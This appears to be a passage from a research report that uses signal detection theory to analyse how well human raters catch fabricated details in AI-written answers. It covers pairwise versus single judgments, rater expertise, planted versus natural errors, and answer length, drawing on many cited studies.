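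Swapping the order of the two answers doesn't correct for a preference for a style, because the style moves with the answer. Watts and colleagues noticed that their raters tended to prefer friendly answers with good formatting, colloquial language and examples. If the fabricated answer has such a style, and the style counts for as much as one unit of evidence, a rater with a d' of 1 will choose the clean answer only 50% of the time. At one and a half units, the rater will choose it only 36% of the time, even though their sensitivity hasn't changed.

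### Experiments with both formats

The √2 result assumes that d' is the same in both tasks. Yeshurun and colleagues found little support for this assumption and rejected the predicted √2 advantage in their own experiment. In a memory study, *Declines in Representational Quality and Strategic Retrieval Processes Contribute to Age-Related Increases in False Recognition*, younger and older adults both scored higher in forced choice than in yes/no recognition, even when both results were expressed as d'. The √2 factor is best treated as a benchmark for an ideal observer.

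A more specific reason for doubt with model answers is that raters may work differently when judging one answer than when choosing between two. Watts and colleagues collected about 90,000 human judgments of 30 models in ten Indian languages. Raters compared pairs of answers and also rated single answers for hallucination, task quality and language. They agreed slightly more on the pairs (a kappa of 0.54, against 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Most of those who gave feedback found comparison easier because they didn't have to examine every aspect of an answer. Rating single answers took longer because raters had to search online to check for hallucinations.

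Choosing between two answers can lose its theoretical advantage over judging one if raters look claims up when judging single answers but skim pairs. A rater would be right 77% of the time when checking single answers with a d' of 1.5, and 76% of the time when skimming pairs with a d' of 1.

The closest controlled comparison of formats with human raters concerns translation errors. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), 18 professional translators evaluated news texts translated from Chinese to English or from English to German. They worked under three conditions: marking errors in a single translation, marking errors in two translations side by side, and only choosing the better of two. The same three translators judged each translation under all three conditions.

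The translators marked errors much more consistently when they saw two translations side by side. When the same error appeared in two Chinese–English translations, their markings of it matched 27% of the time if they had seen the translations separately and 67.5% if they had seen them together. For English–German, the figures were 45% and 79%. Agreement between translators on which text was better also rose, from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese–English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English–German, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they picked a winner without marking errors, agreement was 0.24 for both language pairs, so most of the English–German gain disappeared. Viewing translations separately seems to add a good deal of noise, and comparing them removes some of it, much as a positive correlation (r) does in Thurstone's formula.

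It is less clear whether the translators detected more errors side by side. In the Chinese–English data, they marked more major accuracy errors that way, and a check of 50 passages from one system found many that they had not marked when they saw one translation at a time. The English–German data showed no such increase. Song and colleagues had no answer key, so the extra marks could be real errors, false alarms or a mixture. The translators may have become better at spotting errors or just more willing to mark them. The single-translation data also came from 2023 and the rest from 2024.

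Studies of language models as judges have answer keys, though their results may not apply to people. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested five models on 403 pairs of answers. In each pair, only one answer made appropriate use of what the system knew about the user. When the models scored answers singly from 1 to 5, the right answer scored higher in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%, leaving about 1% in the wrong order. If ties were split evenly, single scoring would be right in 81% of pairs. When the models compared the two answers directly, they chose the right one in 89.0% of pairs and the wrong one in 11%. Direct comparison identified the right answer in many of the tied pairs but chose the wrong one in others.

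Comparison can also make irrelevant features more influential. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), adding an appealing but irrelevant feature, such as a more assertive tone, reversed 35% of model judges' pairwise preferences but changed only 9% of their single scores. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) used models to mark translation errors. When the models saw two translations instead of one, they marked a smaller share of the true errors, but a larger share of their marks were correct. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share of true errors marked fell from 38.9% to 32.5%, and the share of marks that were correct rose from 49.1% to 53.7%. A stricter criterion for marking errors would produce this pattern, which contrasts with the increase in marks that Song and colleagues saw in Chinese–English.

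### Pairs that do not fit the textbook case

The derivation assumed a pair with one fabricated answer and one clean one, but many pairs in ordinary preference data are not like this. If 30% of answers contain a fabricated detail, independently of one another, 42% of pairs will contain exactly one such answer, 49% none and 9% two. If the rate is 5%, fewer than 10% of pairs will contain exactly one, and raters' choices in the other pairs don't show whether they can tell a fabricated answer from a clean one.

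Raters often pick a winner even when both answers contain fabrications. In Watts and colleagues' data, people did so in 53% of the pairs in which human raters had judged both answers hallucinated, although they could have declared a tie. GPT-4 picked a winner in 87% of the same pairs. The choice may be sensible, because one answer may contain less fabrication or be more useful in other ways. But a reward model trained on these choices receives only the information that one answer beat the other. If both answers contain the same fabrication, its effect cancels out in the comparison, as does the effect of a rater's general leniency.

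Thurstone's law allows no "equal" judgments, so a rater who sees no difference has to guess. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (2017) warns that these guesses can be biased, and that order effects make data pooled over both presentation orders uninterpretable. A rater who always picks the first answer when undecided will appear to have a position bias, even if position doesn't affect their choice when they can see a difference.

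Offering a tie option avoids the guessing, but researchers then have to decide how to count the ties. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), raters called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. In the other 57, their preference agreed with an automatic correctness score 41 times, or 72%. Counting each tie as half an agreement is also legitimate, and gives 63% across all 96 pairs.

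Dropping ties can also inflate a score gap, depending on how ties arise. Bradley reviews two extensions of his model that allow ties. In Rao and Kupper's version, a rater declares a tie when the difference they perceive falls below a threshold, and the probability that i beats j becomes πᵢ ÷ (πᵢ + θπⱼ), with θ above 1. With a true gap of 1.15 and a θ of 2, raters choose the clean answer in 61% of pairs and the fabricated one in 14%, and declare a tie in 25%. If ties are discarded, the clean answer wins 82% of the remaining pairs and the fitted gap rises to 1.50. In Davidson's version, ties leave the ratio of wins to losses unchanged, so discarding them leaves the gap at 1.15. Bradley says that the two versions give very similar results in applications and that the choice between them seems to be a matter of intuitive appeal, so it may not be possible to tell from the data which correction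 is right.

Some researchers also discard weak preferences. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices after three days and picked the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. They were more consistent when they had first called an answer "much better" (74%) than when they had called it "slightly better" (59%), and the researchers tested models only on the "much better" comparisons. This gives cleaner data, but a rater who half notices a fabricated detail will probably express only a slight preference, so the filter may remove the cases where detection is hardest.

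### "Better" and "supported" as questions

Studies rarely ask raters the question that the derivation assumes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked participants which answer they would prefer to receive. *Search Arena* (2025), which collected more than 12,000 votes on answers from models with web search, explicitly does not treat the winning answer as objectively correct.

Researchers can estimate what else drives the votes by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model for differences between the answers, such as in the number of citations. In *Search Arena* the coefficient for citations was 0.209, so each normalised unit of difference multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 1.23. Users favoured answers with more citations even when the citations did not support the claims they were attached to. *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, found a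 coefficient of only 0.039, and its users clearly preferred citations that did support the claims. The difference suggests that how much votes reflect checking depends on who the voters are and what they are judging.

These coefficients also depend on which other variables the statistical model includes. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analysed *SciArena* votes with separate terms for the number of citations and their diversity. More diverse citations raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points per standard deviation, but having more citations now lowered it by 3.5 points.

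A fitted score therefore combines detection with taste, and reading it as detection alone can be badly misleading. Suppose that raters with a d' of 1 would give a clean answer a lead of 1.15, but the fabricated answer is livelier, which adds 0.8 to its score. If the two effects are additive, the lead shrinks to 0.35 and the clean answer wins 59% of the time. Working backwards through the √2 formula would then give a d' of about 0.3 instead of 1.

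The reverse inference also fails, because different kinds of raters can produce the same score. One group might notice the fabricated detail in 52% of pairs, always reject it when they do, and otherwise choose at random. They would pick the clean answer 76% of the time. A second group might notice every fabrication but still prefer the fabricated answer in 24% of pairs for its other merits. Both groups would yield a gap of 1.15, so a reward model trained on their choices would get the same signal from each, even though the first group needs better ways to check facts and the second needs different instructions. Finding out how much weight raters give to factual errors therefore requires evidence beyond their choices.

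Pooled scores can also mislead when raters have different tastes. Thurstone cautioned that his method was unsafe for a group divided by prejudices about some element of the specimens. In Bradley's example, two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets. One judge chose the first diet in 1 of 10 comparisons, and the second judge chose it in 7 of 10. The pooled scores ranked that diet last, the opposite of the second judge's opinion. If half the raters care most about accuracy and half about tone, their pooled scores may not reflect the preferences of either half.

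Researchers have to control both the pair and the question to estimate sensitivity from choices. They could show raters two summaries of the TechCorp article that are identical except that one includes Jane Smith's invented praise, randomise the order, and ask which summary contains a claim that the article does not support. Taste would then have little effect on the choice, and d' would equal √2 times the z-value of the share of correct choices. Asking the same raters which summary they prefer would show how often they choose a fabrication that they can identify.

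## How subtlety and the rater's knowledge affect detection

A d' value describes how a particular rater performs on a particular set of items. It can change if the fabrications are easier to spot or if a rater with more or less knowledge of the subject reads them.

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, had a model explain how Napoleon's height compared with that of other men of his time. Its accurate answer put him at about 5 feet 6.5 inches, slightly below average. The model then wrote two false versions, one that made him 5 feet 4 inches and "notably shorter" than other men, and one that made him 7 feet 2 inches. Almost any reader would doubt the 7-foot-2 version. A historian of the period would also doubt the 5-foot-4 version, but someone who grew up with the legend that Napoleon was tiny may find it more believable than the truth.

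*Subtlety* here means how close a fabricated claim is to what the rater would expect to be true, so the same claim can be subtle for one rater and obvious to another. A subtle fabrication adds little to the rater's evidence that the claim is fabricated, so its bell curve lies close to the curve for supported claims. If a rater believes a false legend, the false answer may even seem less suspicious than the true one, which would make d' negative for that item.

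Researchers have to measure subtlety separately from detection, or it becomes true by definition that raters miss subtle fabrications. For example, they could first ask people similar to the raters to guess Napoleon's height, then measure how subtle each false height is by how close it is to those guesses.

How easily a reader notices an error depends on what the reader knows, but the error's potential harm does not. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in clinics (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), describes a speech recognition system that changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. An orthodontist expects a figure in hours and should see the mistake at once, while a new patient doesn't know what to expect and might follow the instruction.

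### Two degrees of fabrication

Nahar and colleagues took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. The September 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answered each question, and the researchers checked these genuine answers by hand. To get false versions, they told the model it was playing a game it could win by hallucinating. "Minor" hallucinations changed small details or added an exciting twist and had to stay believable, while "major" ones contained substantial, noticeable fabrications.

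Each of the 419 participants, all adults in the United States, saw 18 questions, six with genuine answers, six with minor hallucinations and six with major ones. The kind of answer shown for each question rotated between participants, so differences between the three kinds can't come from the questions. Participants rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). The average ratings were 3.98 for genuine answers, 3.29 for minor hallucinations and 2.56 for major ones. About half the participants were warned with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. Their averages were 4.00, 3.13 and 2.30.

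The study's appendix also gives the share of answers that participants judged correctly and the share they were unsure about; they judged the rest wrongly. In the table, only a verdict of "inaccurate" counts as a flag for d'.

| Answer | Warning | Called inaccurate | Unsure | Called accurate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | No | 8.6% | 18.9% | 72.5% | |
| Genuine | Yes | 8.0% | 19.9% | 72.1% | |
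| Minor hallucination | No | 25.3% | 24.6% | 50.1% | 0.70 |
| Minor hallucination | Yes | 31.8% | 22.5% | 45.8% | 0.93 |
| Major hallucination | No | 48.4% | 24.3% | 27.3% | 1.32 |
| Major hallucination | Yes | 57.4% | 19.9% | 22.7% | 1.59 |

Unwarned participants in Nahar and colleagues' study could tell hallucinations from genuine answers, though only weakly when the hallucinations were minor. They flagged minor hallucinations about three times as often as genuine answers, and major ones more than five times as often. Nahar and colleagues describe them as performing at or below chance because they caught only 25% of minor and 48% of major hallucinations. This is too harsh, because someone who flagged at random would flag genuine answers just as often as hallucinations. The participants were also very reluctant to flag, with a c of about 1.0 for minor hallucinations, and they accepted half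 of those outright.

The warning seems to have raised participants' sensitivity, perhaps because they read more carefully, rather than making them more suspicious of everything. The hit rate on minor hallucinations rose from 25% to 32%, while false alarms fell slightly, from 8.6% to 8.0%. If the warning had only lowered participants' criterion for flagging an answer, the same rise in hits would have come with a rise in false alarms to about 12%. The results are similar when "unsure" counts as a flag. Warned participants doubted 54% of minor hallucinations and 77% of major ones, compared with 50% and 73% for unwarned participants, and both groups doubted about 28% of genuine answers.

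However, the size of the gain is uncertain. When "unsure" is counted as a flag, d' rises only from 0.59 to 0.69 for minor hallucinations and from 1.20 to 1.33 for major ones. The ROC slope, estimated roughly from the two cut-offs, is about 0.85 without the warning and 0.7 with it. d_a, which allows for slopes below 1, rises from 0.55 to 0.60 for minor hallucinations and from 1.20 to 1.34 for major ones. The gain may therefore be very small for subtle fabrications, where raters most need help.

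Nahar and colleagues report no standard deviations, but their test statistics imply that the warning lowered participants' average ratings by 0.22 standard deviations for minor hallucinations and 0.30 for major ones. The change for genuine answers was 0.04 and could easily be due to chance. These figures describe differences between people's averages over six answers, so they aren't comparable with d'.

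The two degrees of fabrication also differed in style. When asked what colour the Sun is in space, the model correctly answered white. The minor hallucination began with "Surprisingly" and gave the colour as pale violet. The major one described the colour as a closely guarded secret of space agencies, then gave it as neon green. A reader could distrust the claim of secrecy without knowing anything about the Sun. When participants explained their suspicions, 71% mentioned unverifiable claims and 58% mentioned logical errors, both of which readers can notice without knowing the right answer. Part of the gap in detection between minor and major hallucinations may therefore be due to tone rather than how far the answers were from the truth.

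The answers came from a model that is now three years old. Newer models can probably write more convincing false answers, and participants might catch fewer of them. The participants also worked quickly, taking a median of under 16 minutes for the whole survey, or less than a minute per answer.

Before rating accuracy, participants could like or dislike each answer. They liked 71% of genuine answers, 52% of those with minor hallucinations and 34% of those with major ones. The warning led them to dislike more of the hallucinated answers but had no significant effect on likes. Training a model on these likes would reward answers with minor hallucinations about three quarters as often as genuine ones.

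### Knowledge that raters have but do not use

Raters can also miss a false detail even when they know the true one. Most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although many of them know that the story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) recounts the first experiments, by Erickson and Mattson, in which people answered 52% of such questions as if nothing were wrong despite having the relevant knowledge. The false name fooled more people when it was closer in meaning to the true one, and replacing Moses with Nixon eliminated the illusion.

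One explanation is that readers compare only part of a sentence with what they remember and stop when enough of it matches. If so, how subtle a fabrication is depends on what comes to mind during reading, which may be much vaguer than what the rater could recall if asked. Moving the false name to the front of the sentence and asking for a true-or-false verdict cut the rate of mistaken answers to 27%, presumably because readers paid more attention to the name.

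Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted in this way, and told them to choose "can't say" if a question was unanswerable. The students chose it for 39% of distorted questions and 11% of undistorted ones. With these as the hit rate and false-alarm rate, d' is 0.98 and c is 0.76, close to the values for rater A. Ignorance explains only some of the misses, since other students from the same population could supply the true detail about 70% of the time when asked directly. In later experiments, Speckmann and Unkelbach offered money for correct answers, which reduced the illusion only slightly. Paying raters for accuracy may therefore prevent few of these misses.

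People do much better when they have just seen the evidence and know exactly what to compare. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, recorded the brain activity of 27 people as they checked sentences a small vision-language model had written about photographs. Participants looked at a photograph for six seconds, read one sentence about it word by word, and said whether the two matched. Half of the 120 sentences contained an error the model had made on its own.

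Participants judged 84% of the sentences correctly. They caught 91% of errors about how things were related, 89% of errors about which things were present, and 86% of errors about attributes such as number, but these differences were not significant. Given the overall score, these rates imply that participants rejected roughly 20% of accurate sentences. The resulting d' of about 2 is far above the 0.70 for Nahar and colleagues' minor hallucinations. But Zhu and colleagues had also picked sentences that clearly contained an error, so the fresh evidence doesn't explain the whole difference.

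When participants caught an error, their brain response to the wrong word differed from their response to accurate words within about a tenth of a second, but when they missed one, there was no significant difference. A classifier trained on the recordings could separate caught errors from accurate words, but did little better than chance with missed ones. Zhu and colleagues infer that a missed hallucination never triggers the usual process of checking. If they are right, telling raters to flag more readily would not recover many of these misses, because the raters have no unreported doubt to act on. The evidence is limited, though. Participants missed only about seven errors each, and the study could reliably detect only medium or large differences, so a faint doubt might not have shown up.

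### What expertise adds

The clearest comparison of experts with lay readers uses errors made by people rather than models. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, collected errors that radiologists had made in routine work and that a reader could find in the text without seeing the scan. Eight people then read 100 reports containing a total of 120 errors and 100 reports without any. The readers were two senior radiologists, two junior radiologists, two physicians in other specialties, and two people with no medical training.

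| Readers | All errors found | False-positive rate | Clinically significant errors found | Other errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 78% | 0% | 81% | 71% |
| Junior radiologists | 80% | 1% | 79% | 80% |
| Other physicians | 66% | 13% | 69% | 57% |
| Nonphysicians | 38% | 17% | 32% | 53% |

The readers with less relevant knowledge found fewer errors and also raised more false alarms, so a difference in response bias can't explain these results. d' is roughly 0.65 for the nonphysicians, 1.5 for the other physicians and above 3 for the radiologists. These values are approximate because the detection rate counts errors, whereas the false-positive rate probably counts reports. Individual differences also matter with two readers per group. One nonphysician found 46% of the errors and the other found 30%. Seniority among radiologists made no clear difference, which suggests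 that knowledge of the field matters more here than long experience in it.

The last two columns show why it is useful to separate harm from subtlety. Nonradiology physicians found clinically significant errors, which could lead a doctor to misread the report, somewhat easier to detect than other errors, but nonphysicians found them harder. The nonphysicians did especially badly on omissions, detecting 20%, compared with 75% for the senior radiologists. To notice an omission, a reader has to know what the report should contain. If lay raters are more likely to miss the dangerous errors, an overall detection rate will make their checking look safer than it is.

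Expertise helps less with details that even an expert has no reason to know. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering*, asked ten scientists to judge a model's answers to questions about the scientists' own papers. All ten spotted places where the model had misinterpreted a paper. One noticed that the model had explained a diffractive optic by reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion but had left out diffraction, the principle the optic works by. Most lay readers would probably have found that explanation convincing.

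However, only one of the ten noticed fabricated citation details without prompting, and that was because the model had got the scientist's own name wrong. Such details can be hard for anyone to spot, because a wrong page number or digital identifier looks much like a right one and few authors remember the identifiers of their own papers. When the scientists went through the answers again with a checklist that named this kind of error, eight reported fabricated citation information. The checklist clearly directed their attention, but they always used it on the second reading, so rereading may explain some of the improvement. Martin-Boyle and colleagues don't report how often the checklist led the scientists to object to a correct citation.

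Experts also miss errors in their own field when checking is only one part of a routine task. In an April 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to review and edit. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that four of the drafts contained errors. One misspelled the name of a medication, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

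Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians dealt inadequately with each of the four errors, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The average physician missed two thirds of the errors, as PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* notes, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four edited each draft but left the error in place.

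This is good evidence that medical training does not guarantee detection in routine conditions. The physicians surely knew about ketoacidosis, yet only five flagged that error. The miss rate was also about the same for a misspelling as for two possible emergencies, although four errors are too few to show that harm makes no difference. Some of the errors were not strictly fabricated details, since outdated advice once had support and failing to recognise an emergency is largely an omission.

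The published hit rate isn't enough to calculate how sensitive the physicians were, because sensitivity also depends on how often they made similar corrections to the 14 sound drafts. If they "corrected" a third of those as well, their d' was 0. If they corrected 5%, it was about 1.2, and at 1% it was about 1.9. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians grew less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. That could mean that they needed more evidence before intervening, that they took in less of what they read, or both. The study also had no lay readers for comparison, so it didn't measure how much medical training helped.

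### Planted errors and the errors models make on their own

Most of the errors that raters missed in Nahar and colleagues' study were ones a model had written on request. It is not obvious whether people find such errors easier or harder to detect than those that occur naturally.

Planted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones. A model told to fabricate may overdo it, as with the neon green Sun, and a changed detail may clash with the accurate text around it. A natural error is a detail to which the model gave a high probability in that context, and readers may find it likely too. But planted errors can also be harder to detect, because someone can take a true answer and change only one small thing. Natural errors sometimes lead to further mistakes, which give a rater more chances to notice that something is wrong. In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study, the model interpreted "BVI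 noise" as "boundary value problem" instead of "blade vortex interaction", then discussed the wrong kind of physics. It also cited page 13 of a ten-page article.

Tests of automatic detectors provide some evidence that crudely planted errors are too easy to detect. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that compare the meaning of an answer with its source. These detectors raised no false alarms when researchers had created the hallucinations by swapping answers between questions, but the false-alarm rate was 100% on HaluEval, whose false answers stay close to the source. ChatGPT wrote most of HaluEval's errors on request, so this difference may have more to do with how carefully the errors were planted than with whether they were planted or natural. *The Semantic Illusion*, however, presents it as a contrast between synthetic and real hallucinations.

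Zhou and colleagues also tested language models on 100 English reports with inserted errors. The two best models found 93% and 94% of the inserted errors, compared with 80% and 83% of the natural errors in the Chinese reports. This gap is consistent with inserted errors being easier to find, but the reports also differed in language and hospital, and no human readers took the English test.

Natural errors can evidently be easier or harder for people to catch than planted ones. People caught 25% of the minor planted hallucinations and 48% of the major ones. They caught close to 90% of the natural errors about photographs, but only one scientist in ten noticed the natural errors in citations. An error's subtlety to the person reading it seems to matter more than its origin. Belikova and Rykov argue that an automatic detector's score reflects both the detector and the benchmark, and the same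 is true of a human rater's hit rate. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* models its planted errors on hallucination patterns seen in practice, which makes them more realistic in kind but doesn't guarantee that they are as hard to spot as natural ones.

Unlike studies of planted errors, studies of natural errors can include only errors that somebody has already found. Zhou and colleagues drew theirs from reports that hospital staff had later corrected, and Zhu and colleagues chose clear cases by hand. Both sets probably lack the subtlest natural errors, so the measured hit rates are likely too high.

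Natural errors are also much rarer than planted ones in experiments. O'Kane and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of 1.47% of sentences in AI-written clinical notes, and 44% of those hallucinated sentences could have caused major harm. In Nahar and colleagues' study, two thirds of the answers were fabricated. That difference could shift a rater's threshold for flagging an error, even if the individual errors were equally subtle. To isolate the effect of planting, researchers would have to give the same raters natural and planted errors of the same type, at the same rate, after other people had judged how plausible each one was. None of these studies did so.

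## How the length of an answer affects detection

Many of the fabrications discussed so far appeared in short texts, such as a single sentence about a photograph, but chatbots often write several paragraphs. A longer answer contains more claims that can be wrong and, if the rater's time is fixed, leaves less time to check each one. Both effects make it harder to tell a fabricated answer from a clean one, which lowers d' for the whole answer. A longer answer may also look more credible, whether or not it is more accurate. This mainly makes raters more willing to accept what they read, which raises c.

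### One fabrication among many claims

Suppose a rater reads an answer with n claims, at most one of them fabricated. The rater can distinguish a fabricated claim from a supported one with a d' of 1.5, and flags the answer if the evidence against any claim exceeds a criterion k. Researchers use the same model for people searching a display for a target. In *Concurrent evaluation of independently cued features during perceptual decisions and saccadic targeting*, the observer compares every object with the target and reports a target if the best match passes a criterion. *Visual Clutter Causes High-Magnitude Errors* explains that adding objects makes the task harder because the observer has to monitor all of them and each one adds noise.

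A supported claim stays below the criterion with probability Φ(k), so a clean answer escapes a flag with probability Φ(k)ⁿ. If the rater keeps false alarms on clean answers at 20%, then

Φ(k)ⁿ = 0.8, which gives k = z(0.8^(1/n)).

The fabricated claim exceeds the criterion with probability

Φ(d' − k).

With one claim, k is 0.84 and the rater catches the fabrication 75% of the time. With 10 claims, k has to rise to 2.01 and the catch rate falls to 30%. With 30 claims, k is 2.44 and the catch rate is 17%.

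| Claims in the answer | False alarms per supported claim | Fabricated claim caught | Answer flagged for any reason | d' for the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 75% | 75% | 1.50 |
| 4 | 5.4% | 46% | 54% | 0.95 |
| 10 | 2.2% | 30% | 43% | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.7% | 17% | 33% | 0.41 |

The rater is equally good at judging a single claim in every row. Detection gets worse only because the rater must require stronger evidence before flagging each claim, to avoid flagging too many clean answers. If the rater kept the criterion that suits a single claim, they would still catch 75% of fabrications but would flag 89% of clean answers with 10 claims and almost every clean answer with 30. To catch 75% without the extra false alarms, they would need a d' per claim of about 2.7 for 10 claims and 3.1 for 30. The radiologists who checked reports in their own field did about that well, but the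 lay readers in the same study did far worse.

The rater also flags some fabricated answers for the wrong reason. With 30 claims, about half of the flags on fabricated answers come only from doubts about a supported claim. A study that records just the verdict on the whole answer would count these flags as hits, so asking raters which claim they object to is useful.

The calculation assumes that the evidence varies independently from claim to claim, but a rater who finds the topic unfamiliar or the tone suspicious may doubt every claim in an answer a little more. False alarms then cluster in the same answers, so the rater can use a lower criterion. If the evidence for different claims has a correlation of 0.5, the catch rate is about 39% with 10 claims and 27% with 30, which is a smaller but still large decline. Shared doubts matter less if the rater only has to pick the most doubtful claim.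 *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules* makes this point about searching several locations, where noise common to all of them raises or lowers every response together and so doesn't change which is largest.

### Longer answers contain more errors

The fabricated answers discussed so far each contained one fabrication, whatever their length, but real answers tend to contain more as they get longer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. An automatic checker split each answer into claims and looked for support in Wikipedia and then in Google results. The share of supported claims, called factual precision, fell from 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in 500-word ones,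 and from 98.1% to 96.9% for the other subjects.

Longer answers also make more claims, so these seemingly small declines come with a large increase in the number of unsupported claims. If a 500-word biography makes five times as many claims as a 100-word one, it contains nearly nine times as many unsupported ones.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline in precision. One was that early errors lead to later ones. When they changed a fact in the opening sentence and let the model continue, the precision of the remaining sentences was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original opening. An unsupported claim made the next claim only slightly more likely to be unsupported. Another was that models lose accuracy after a long stretch of text, but a 200-word section on a person's career was about 92.5% accurate however much text came before it.

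The remaining explanation, called facts exhaustion, is that the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then has to add less reliable details. When GPT-4o wrote 400 words about one part of a person's life, its precision was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points lower than when it divided the 400 words between two parts. For example, the 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru correctly gives February 2010 as the start of his term as chief justice in Andhra Pradesh, but the 200-word version puts his promotion in 2009. If facts exhaustion is the main cause, the extra errors in long answers will often be obscure details like this date, which few raters could recognise as wrong.

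The size of the decline is uncertain. The checker agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89% of claims, so it was wrong about as often as it reported an error in the longest biographies. It may also have had more trouble finding support for true but obscure details, which would exaggerate the decline. Zhao and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

Some of the biographies contained about 60 claims after the opening sentence, five or six of them unsupported. With 60 claims, the rater in the derivation would catch only about 12% of the unsupported ones but have roughly an even chance of catching at least one. Raters can therefore raise more justified flags on longer answers even though they miss a larger share of the fabrications.

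Studies that count answers rather than claims show a much steeper rise. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), one model hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its answers and 85% of the longest fifth. Longer answers contain more claims, so this share would rise even if the claims were equally reliable at every length. If 5.5% of claims were unsupported, 43% of answers with 10 claims would contain at least one unsupported claim, and so would 82% of answers with 30.

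Length can still be a useful warning sign. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, used the length of an answer to predict whether it contained a hallucination. For Gemini 3 Flash, the area under the ROC curve was 0.90, which corresponds to a d' of about 1.8. A rater who distrusted that model's longest answers would detect hallucinated answers better than most of the human readers described so far.

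### Less time for each claim

Theories of attention differ on whether people must divide a limited capacity among the items in front of them. *A major role for retrieval and/or comparison in the set-size effects* reviews theories on both sides. In the table above, d' per claim stays at 1.5 however many claims there are, which assumes no such limit. But a rater with a fixed amount of time must divide that time among the claims.

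If a rater averages a series of independent impressions of a claim, d' grows with the square root of the time spent on it. Under this rule, if the time that gave a d' of 1.5 for one claim has to cover 10, d' per claim falls to 0.47 and the catch rate to 6%, compared with 30% when time is unlimited. With 30 claims, the catch rate is below 2%. The rater would do slightly better to check two of the 10 claims at random and ignore the rest, which would catch about 8%. The square-root rule is only an illustration. Looking up a claim takes a minimum amount of time and may then settle whether it is true, which makes it even less sensible to spread the time evenly. The calculation also leaves out any fatigue over a session.

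Checking properly takes much longer than raters usually get. Experts needed about six minutes per fact in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), partly because they had to read a long text to verify each one. At that rate, checking a biography with 60 claims would take six hours. Wen and colleagues' raters had three minutes per question. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) puts the cost of verifying claims from model answers at about $7.50 each, or $450 for the same biography.

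### Length as a sign of credibility

To test whether people believe longer answers more readily, researchers need to vary length without making the answers more accurate. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) did this as part of a larger study of how well people judge a model's reliability. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

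Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia, it was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true or false. The questions covered a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

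The researchers measured calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual share of correct answers, and the area under the ROC curve, which here measures success at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error, people reading ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
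| Calibration error, people reading matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Area under the curve, model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Area under the curve, people reading ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Area under the curve, people reading matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right, particularly on the multiple-choice questions. They were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with areas under the curve that correspond to a d' of 0.3 to 0.4, compared with 0.9 to 1.1 for the models. The models therefore had information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey.

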